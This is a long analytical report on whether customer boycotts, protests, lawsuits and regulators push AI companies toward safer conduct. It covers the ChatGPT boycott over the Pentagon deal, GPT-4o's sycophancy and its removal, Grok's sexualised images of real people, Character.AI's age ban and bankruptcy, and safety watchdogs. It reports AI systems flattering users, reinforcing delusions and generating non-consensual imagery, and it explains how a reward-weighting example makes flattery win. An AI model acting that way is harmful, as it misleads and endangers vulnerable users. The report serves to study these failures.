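The timing also makes OpenAI's missed targets poor evidence of the boycott's effect. Futurism reported in the spring that the company had fallen short of its goal of a billion weekly users, but the deadline for that goal was the end of 2025, before the boycott began. OpenAI also expected most of its $20 subscribers to move to an $8 plan during 2026, cutting their number by roughly 80% to nine million, so a drop in $20 subscriptions would mostly reflect the cheaper plan.

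Many people who tried Claude kept using ChatGPT. American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in the first three months of 2026 used ChatGPT only 5% less a month later than their average over the previous eight months, according to ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. The drop could mean that many users cut back slightly, or that one in twenty quit completely and the rest changed nothing, but either way most kept both apps. Sensor Tower could not say whether Claude had grown because of the Pentagon dispute or because its models had improved.

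### Did customers reward Anthropic for its limits?

A boycott that sends customers to a more careful rival could do more for safety than one that only hurts its target. The rival earns money from its caution, and other companies notice and compete to be careful too. This works only if customers know which company is more careful and the reward for caution outweighs its cost.

Anthropic clearly gained customers in the short run. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, and revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28% and then 25%. Alberto wrote in early March that Claude's paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, though some of the new ones must have joined before the dispute.

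The government's punishment may have cost Anthropic more than these customers brought in. The company says the supply chain label cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned share sale, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Among Claude's users, 13% pay for a plan. If that rate applies to its 56 million app users and each subscriber pays $20 a month, consumer subscriptions bring in about $1.7 billion a year. Even if the dispute had brought in all of those subscribers, the income might not have covered Anthropic's losses. Anthropic made its estimate of the losses while suing the government, which gave it a reason to emphasise the harm, and Amodei had said in March that most customers were unaffected. The subscription figure also leaves out companies that chose Claude because they trusted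 Anthropic more.

The courts have not settled whether the punishment was legal. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. If Anthropic eventually wins, keeping such limits will look much less risky to other developers.

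The new customers' motives are also uncertain. QuitGPT grew out of opposition to Trump, and Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Some may have installed Claude to annoy the president, and would have done the same for any company he attacked. Others may have thought they were choosing a company that stays out of war, but Amodei said in his statement that the military was already using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations. TechSpot cites a later report that the NSA was using a Claude model for offensive hacking.

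Not everyone who left ChatGPT chose Claude. QuitGPT also recommended Gemini and several privacy-focused chatbots, and Google later signed a Pentagon deal too. People who moved to Gemini in protest punished OpenAI without rewarding a company for refusing anything.

Customers could take sides only because the government turned a contract negotiation into a public fight. Otherwise they could not have learned which military uses each company allowed. Most differences in how carefully companies test their models are never publicized this way.

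### Whether the limits concern use or safety

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is a decision about how Claude may be used. Amodei didn't claim that Claude would do the job badly. A more capable and reliable model would make the surveillance more harmful, so testing could not remove the objection.

The ban on fully autonomous weapons restricts how the models are used, for a safety reason. Amodei refused to allow this use because the models make too many mistakes, and he would presumably reconsider if they became reliable enough and humans could oversee them properly. A developer who holds back a model until it passes a test reasons the same way.

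Anthropic also enforces its limits partly by building restrictions into Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Training a model to refuse harmful work is a safety decision by most definitions, but the judges accepted the Pentagon's argument that the restrictions were themselves dangerous, because "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make a military operation fail.

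OpenAI's filters and its cloud-only requirement are also safety decisions, but it announced them on 28 February, before it gave way to the backlash. The amendment of 2 March changed only what the Pentagon may do with the models. QuitGPT's demands after the contract were about donations, surveillance and weapons, so OpenAI could have met them all without testing its next model any more thoroughly. A call to boycott AI because of its catastrophic risks came only in September, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026).

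## GPT-4o: complaints about its flattery and protests at its removal

Ten months before the Pentagon boycott, users complained that an update had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, absurdly flattering. In response, OpenAI changed the model and the way it tests new ones. That August, many users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and the company gave in again.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. People on X and Reddit were soon baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. One user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. Researchers call such flattery and excessive agreement sycophancy. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o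 (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that the model was manipulating people by calling them divine.

Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised safety concerns about their mental health.

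In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought this lacked detail, but compared the company's longer account of 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

According to that account, OpenAI updates a model by first training it on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

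An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings and the main signal gets the rest:

- The honest answer scores 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w, which equals 0.8 − 0.3w.
- The flattering answer scores 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, which equals 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds one third. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal still favours honesty.

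OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the problem, and none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour problems, such as deception, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to testing by hand and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. These safety decisions are on the fifth step of the scale of concessions, a step that none of the customer campaigns over games, books, films or adverts reached.

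Complaints probably weren't the only cause of the rollback, since OpenAI was also watching its own internal signals that weekend. Conceding was easy, too, because the company had an older version ready. According to To Vima, the restored version was still sycophantic.

### The return of GPT-4o

On Thursday 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. By Sunday Sam Altman had said GPT-4o would return, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Altman called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on for work. Only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back.

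*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and coded it for ten kinds of dependence or attachment. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both.

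People who used GPT-4o for work said they had spent time learning its quirks and building routines around it. One called it a partner in a creative business and said its removal without notice was a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative or unpleasant to work with.

Users who had lost a companion wrote about their grief. Some had given GPT-4o a name and felt that the character could not survive in another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote. Others said it had comforted them through anxiety and depression. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents.

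Many also objected to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai searched the posts for key phrases to test whether this complaint went with a particular kind of protest. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also spoke of rights, consent or a voice in decisions, compared with 14.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Of the posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 51.6% made such claims. Language about grief or betrayal was not significantly more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice.

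Lai concludes that the forced removal turned private grievances into a collective protest. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The 51.6% comes from 16 of only 31 posts. The two measures also overlap, since "removed without consent" counts as a loss of choice and "consent" as a claim about rights, so part of the association may come from the definitions. Everyone in the sample had chosen to use the hashtag, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so the study can't show how many ChatGPT users missed GPT-4o. It also leaves out posts in other languages, although Sixth Tone describes a woman in China who held a funeral for her "digital husband" when OpenAI finally retired the model.

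Few of the posts discussed moving to another chatbot. Lai explains this with Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). A person who believes that a companion exists only inside GPT-4o cannot take it to a competitor, so they can only complain to OpenAI. Of the 598 replies in the sample, 231 were addressed to Altman.

### The case against GPT-4o

Other people thought OpenAI should have removed GPT-4o sooner. By early February 2026 a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and said most involved GPT-4o. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor who sits on OpenAI's well-being council, told the Journal that the model's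 sycophancy kept many people "glued to it". In a statement that Willison quoted in August 2025, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

None of this shows how often GPT-4o harmed people. The lawsuits are allegations, and GPT-4o would appear in most of the Human Line Project's cases even if it were no worse than its rivals, because it was the model most ChatGPT users had for over a year.

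*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing models directly. The study used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another AI model playing the user, starting from 14 prompts about conspiracy theories, manic or psychotic ideas and pseudoscience. Research assistants graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, including flattery and reinforcing delusions. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was three times GPT-5's. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo, followed by a fake company denial.

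GPT-5 still averaged almost one sycophantic remark per turn and seldom disagreed with the user. The difference between the models may also have been smaller when OpenAI made the switch, because Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests in October, and GPT-5 had behaved far worse in August when tested through the interface for software developers. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o encouraged delusions more readily than GPT-5, but it used a simulated user and only 14 conversations per model in ChatGPT itself, so it cannot show how many real people either model harmed.

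### Retirement in 2026

In September 2025, after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, users noticed that ChatGPT was sending emotional or sensitive messages to a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, defended this as a safety measure, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese account of the campaign to save GPT-4o. Users started another petition, but the switching continued. In October Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults for the time being, but acknowledged that it was harming some users.

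On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered a warmer style and more control over tone. It did not mention harm, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models.

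The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could use it. Only people paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it for each new chat. ChatGPT had roughly 900 million users at the time, and OpenAI's forecasts imply that about 45 million of them subscribed at $20 a month. On those figures, 0.1% of all users would be 900,000 people, or 2% of those subscribers. If all of them had cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost about $216 million, less than 1% of its revenue.

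More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and some posted proof that they had cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o, though business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. About thirty people held a vigil outside the company's headquarters on 28 February, the same Saturday that ChatGPT uninstalls jumped because of the Pentagon contract.

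The protesters wanted much the same thing as in August, but OpenAI now had models designed to replace GPT-4o's warmth, and GPT-4o had become a legal risk. Families had begun suing in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the lawsuits forced the decision to remove GPT-4o. They have an interest in saying so, but what insiders told the Journal about containing harm is consistent with their claim.

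The campaign has since asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. In July 2026 a coalition argued that this would be safe because OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. Those ratings don't cover emotional dependence or delusions, the subject of the lawsuits. If the weights were public, OpenAI could no longer switch sensitive conversations to another model or withdraw GPT-4o again.

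The coalition also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the model. Anthropic made such a promise about its own publicly released models in November 2025. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not replied to the campaign by 11 October 2026. The last dated versions of GPT-4o still available to developers are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI gave those developers three months' notice and ChatGPT's users 15 days. Platformer had argued after the first removal that people deserved at least several months. In November, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported similar complaints after OpenAI set a retirement date for a later model.

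### Why users' approval can conflict with safety

Users could expose the April fault quickly because it showed in single answers. Anyone could ask ChatGPT a silly question, get a silly compliment and post a screenshot, and OpenAI's staff could check it. A delusion that builds up over weeks of private conversation is much harder for others to see. The person affected may not complain, because a chatbot that agrees with a delusion can seem like the only one who understands.

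Ratings have the same weakness. People press the thumbs-up button right after reading an answer, before they know whether the advice was good. They also judge one reply at a time, so a model can keep earning approval by repeating a compliment that is pleasant once. This may be why users in OpenAI's trial liked a version that the public ridiculed within days. To Vima reports that OpenAI had trained earlier updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, and that insiders credited the model with large gains in daily users. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to trust what users liked.

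One critic, Terre, went further, arguing that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal, VentureBeat reports. That goes too far. People also protest when they lose software they need for work, and by this reasoning any well-loved product would look dangerous. Attachment need not be a sign of illness, either. Gerber pointed out in an interview with Fortune (2026) that people form strong feelings for cars and houses. Evidence of harm has to come from what a model does and what happens to its users, as in the tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

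OpenAI took about three days to respond in both April and August, and both times it could simply bring back a model it already had. The April rollback applied to everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, when the service had 500 million weekly users. The August concession at first gave paying customers one extra option, but OpenAI says the feedback behind it also "directly shaped" the personality of two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users had asked for less flattery in April and more warmth in August. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but a developer can't tell from thumbs-up ratings alone which of the two it is rewarding.

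## Grok and Character.AI: outrage over harm, and who made the companies act

OpenAI restored GPT-4o when its users protested, but withdrew it for good after families sued. Courts and regulators had even more influence in two scandals where the public demanded protection from harm. In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI restricted its chatbot Grok, which had been producing sexualised images of real women and children. In November 2025 Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats after parents sued over their children's deaths.

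### Grok's images of real people

xAI built Grok into X, the social network that Musk also controls. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and tell Grok to alter it, and Grok posted the result where everyone could see it. Around the turn of the year, many people used it to undress women. Dozens of users began documenting the images, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok restricts AI image generation on X* (2026). Researchers found that Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, reports Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

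X announced two restrictions within a week, while governments were adding to the pressure almost daily.

| Date in January 2026 | Pressure on X | What X changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India's IT ministry gives X 72 hours to report on what it is doing | |
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
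| 9 | Ofcom's deadline arrives, and three US senators ask Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores | Only paying subscribers can make images with Grok on X |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X announces that Grok will no longer undress real people in photos |

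British ministers had also warned that X could face heavy fines or a block, according to eWEEK's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* (2026). The first restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, which Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) also gives as 9 January. But it did little to stop Grok from making the images. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that day that people could still create them without a subscription in the separate Grok app. That app doesn't share its images publicly, so TechSpot (2026) suspected that X mainly wanted to keep them out of its public feed.

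The paywall made users easier to identify, since subscribers had to give X their payment details, and that might deter some of them. The British prime minister's office said the paywall merely turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. It added that X had shown it could move quickly when it wanted to.

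The second restriction went further and covered subscribers too. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) dates it to Wednesday 14 January. In a statement quoted on Newswav, X also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in underwear or bikinis "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". People in other countries could therefore still generate them, and this part of the statement covered Grok on X, not the separate app. Musk said Grok should still allow some nudity of imaginary adults if users turned on its adult setting. He appeared to blame "adversarial hacking" for the scandal.

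X promised less to women in countries without a suitable law, though they had the same reason to object as women in Britain. This is the best clue to who made X act, and it suggests legal pressure mattered more than users' anger, which would have given the company little reason to vary its promise by country. X's first restriction seems more like a response to fear of bad publicity, because it removed many of the images from view but still let people make them elsewhere.

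Users, advertisers and app stores are weaker explanations. Grok's share of the American chatbot app market had grown strongly over the previous year, so there is no sign of a mass departure, though people could have left later. No advertiser boycott seems to have played a part. Apple and Google kept both apps in their stores, but they may have pressured X in private, and losing access to every iPhone would have hurt X far more than losing access to Indonesia.

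Ofcom welcomed the second restriction but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong, Ofcom (2026) announced on 15 January.

### The European ban on "nudification" apps

The scandal also led to an EU-wide ban on this use of AI. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the global outrage over Grok, and the order of events supports this. The European Commission had proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act on 19 November 2025, before the scandal, to make the Act easier for businesses to follow. Members of the European Parliament then added the ban to their version, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

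Negotiators agreed on the package on 7 May 2026, and it became law in July. The outrage came while legislators already had a bill before them, so they could add a ban to it instead of passing a separate law, which might have taken years.

The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. It covers sexual or intimate images made without the subject's consent, and child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell AI systems designed to make such content or systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and people may not use AI to make it.

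The rule on safety measures matters most for a system like Grok. A developer that built an image generator for other purposes can still break the law by failing to add safeguards. Complying means making a safety decision, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or checking its output before a user sees it. The ban is on the fourth step of the scale of concessions because it binds a whole industry, but it can force developers to take the fifth step.

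It also carries the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Its effect will depend on what regulators accept as "reasonable", since determined users keep finding ways around safeguards.

The same law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, by up to 16 months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The AI industry wanted this delay. Few people outside the field would have noticed it, because it was harder to understand than what was wrong with Grok's images.

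### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. In 2024 they returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal. Weeks later Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued both men, Character.AI and Google. According to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026), she alleged that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots.

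Two families in Texas also sued the company, accusing it of psychologically abusing their children. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a plaintiffs' law firm, later filed three more cases, including one over a girl's death in Colorado. Several states began investigating after Garcia's lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, questioned seven companies about how their chatbots affect children.

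On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day. Fortune (2025) reports that the company said it was responding at least partly to regulators' questions. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also named the lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

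Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said instead that the company wanted to set an example for its industry. "I don't think that they made these changes just because they're good corporate citizens," Garcia said in IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* (2025), adding that a good corporate citizen would never have offered the chatbots to children. The timing supports her explanation, because the ban came a year after her lawsuit, when several regulators were already involved.

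Some users objected when Character.AI tightened its filters after Garcia's lawsuit, complaining on Reddit that it had made their characters dull. The complaints didn't stop the company from imposing the age limit, though it told under-18s that it was "deeply sorry" to remove a key feature. Like the people attached to GPT-4o, these users couldn't take a favourite character to another service.

### What the age limit did to use and revenue

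Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users when it announced the ban, and fewer than 10% said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. A year later the company told a court that it had about 12 million, apparently a fall of 40%. The ban can't easily explain all of it. If every declared minor had left, the company would have lost fewer than 2 million users, at most a quarter of the difference.

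Many children had probably given a false age, so the true effect could be larger. But the company had also introduced adverts and switched to cheaper models, which may have driven adults away. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that the court filing doesn't give a date for the 12 million. That figure may not be comparable with the earlier one.

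Revenue kept growing. Subscriptions and adverts together brought in $5.3 million in August 2026, the company's best month, nine months after the ban took full effect. Monthly advertising revenue had grown from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in just over a year.

The ban may have saved money. In 2025 the company spent about $10 million a month on computing, or 50 cents for each of its 20 million users, while revenue was at most about 27 cents per user. Part of that spending went to training models, which costs the same however many people use them, and teenagers may have chatted more or paid less than adults. But if a typical teenager cost more than they brought in, losing them made the company better off (m was negative in the model of when companies give way), and the ban was an easier concession than it looked.

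### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it told the court that high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had left it unable to support the business. The reasons it gave did not include customers leaving in protest.

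Character.AI's costs alone were enough to make it fail. From January to August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Even in its best month, its revenue was $4.2 million less than that, before legal fees. Its total losses were $8–9 million a month. The company said the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, reports Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

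Other AI companies have lost much more money and survived because investors kept funding them. According to Rijo's summary of the filings, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI. If that is right, the public reaction to the deaths helped decide when the company ran out of money, even though it did not cause the losses. But the company had also lost its founders and spent more on computing than it earned, which gave investors other reasons to stay away. Colin Adams, the chief executive who filed the company's sworn account, was also a senior managing director at its proposed financial adviser. Blaming lawsuits as well as costs would have suited the company, but Adams admitted that it had "at all times" struggled to make a profit.

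### The sale

On 14 October, two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists their conditions, which include:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user types in
- limits on open-ended chats for minors
- safeguards for users in a crisis
- removal of characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers
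- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.

The states had negotiated with Character.AI before the bankruptcy but could not reach an agreement. They complained that the company's existing age limit applied only to users it correctly identified as minors, that children could get around the limit, and that it did not cover a feature called Stories. They also called the limit "voluntary" and warned that a buyer could reverse it at any time. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions, though a judge could still add some to the order approving the sale.

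On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its app, models and brand. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. Disney had earlier demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, complaining that the chatbots were damaging its reputation.

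The buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). But the states think Character.AI recorded many children as adults, in which case those children's conversations would be part of the sale. The buyer says it is committed to keeping the company's safety and privacy standards. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

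### Why the companies acted before any penalty

X announced both restrictions before Ofcom had fined it, and Character.AI announced its age limit before any court had found it liable or any state had sued. X did face one immediate penalty when Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok before the second restriction, but both were small markets compared with the United States or Europe. One could conclude that public outrage was enough by itself.

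The threat of a fine can influence a company before any fine is imposed. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. If X's managers thought there was a 2% chance of the maximum fine, their expected loss would be 0.2% of a year's revenue, about the share that OpenAI may have lost to the ChatGPT boycott. At a 10% chance, the expected loss would be 1%. Defending against an investigation also costs money, even if the company wins.

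The details of the concessions also suggest that the legal threat mattered more than the outrage. X matched its limits to the law, and Character.AI cited regulators when it explained its ban. Regulators and courts could threaten penalties that users could not impose. But regulators might have acted much more slowly without the public. Users' posts gave Ofcom something to ask about within days, and outrage made it risky for politicians to do nothing.

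This worked faster for Grok because its images were public. Character.AI's conversations were private, so outsiders learned about them mostly when a family found them and sued. A lawsuit can also reveal facts a company would rather keep private. Kentucky, which on 8 January 2026 became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, used the company's own records to show that more than 2.1 million American accounts had a declared age under 18. But families and companies can also settle before the evidence becomes public. Character.AI and Google settled the first group of lawsuits that same month, on confidential terms and without admitting liability, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026).

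Regulators can also apply what they learn from one company to its rivals. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, asking for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). An age limit would not meet that request, because the companies would have to change how their models behave for adults as well as children.

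## Boycotts and rating campaigns aimed at how frontier models are built

Regulators could act against Grok and Character.AI because the harm had already happened and had identifiable victims. Campaigners who worry about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, mostly want to prevent harm that has not happened yet. They need a company to run a test, keep a promise or delay a release, none of which customers see. Some campaigners publicise broken promises, some grade the companies, and others ask people to stop using the products. Developers now publish more about their safety work, but they have also dropped some of their most demanding promises, and no campaign has got one reinstated.

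### Watchdogs that check promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project, a small American non-profit, set up a public tracker of which companies had complied. A watchdog can check this kind of promise without access to the models, because it only has to see whether each company has published a framework.

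xAI published only a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would revise it within three months. When the deadline passed in May, The Midas Project pointed this out and TechCrunch reported it. xAI released its framework on 20 August. By then it had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the EU's rules for such models had applied since 2 August. Three months of embarrassment had produced nothing, and the document appeared within three weeks of a legal duty, so the law is the likelier cause.

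The best-known complaint of this type concerned Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer reports what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In June, PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's office in London. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

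The letter asked Google to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, name the outside bodies that test its models, and treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. The last request mattered because Google had called the March version experimental, which gave it a reason to say the model card wasn't yet due. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

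When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety report at the same time, as its critics had wanted. But the letter may not have been the reason. Google had signed the EU's code, and California had passed SB 53, a law that from January 2026 would require large developers to publish safety information when they release a new frontier model. Google also had little to lose by conceding, since a company that has already run its tests can easily report the results a few weeks earlier.

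SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so watchdogs can now accuse a developer that departs from its framework of breaking the law. In February 2026 The Midas Project made that accusation against OpenAI, saying it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI took in every 20 minutes at the time, so the law probably works mainly by making it more embarrassing for companies to break their promises.

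### The promises that developers dropped

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause AI development if it could not be made safe. According to *Do not accept*, a campaign website that cites a TIME article of 24 February, the company dropped the promise in February 2026, saying that a pause made no sense if its rivals kept racing ahead. On 26 February Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, and by the weekend Claude was the most downloaded app in the US App Store. Customers were therefore rewarding Anthropic for its restraint with the Pentagon in the same week that it dropped the pause pledge, which most of them had probably never heard of.

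Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

The difference between these retreats and Google's quicker safety reports fits the model of when companies give way. A report takes some staff time, but a developer that paused alone could lose its best customers and researchers to rivals within months, which makes C, the cost of conceding, enormous. Watchdogs can document that a company has gone back on such a promise, but so far the bad publicity has hurt it far less than keeping the promise would have.

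### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has graded developers since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety (the control of AI systems that could threaten humanity). Each expert graded the companies from A to F, and the institute averaged the grades.

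| Company | Overall grade | One change the reviewers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Restore its commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | C | Stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Make clear who can halt a deployment |
| Meta | D+ | Protect whistleblowers better |
| xAI | F | Build a substantial safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | Publish a full safety framework |
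| Mistral | F | Publish a full safety framework |

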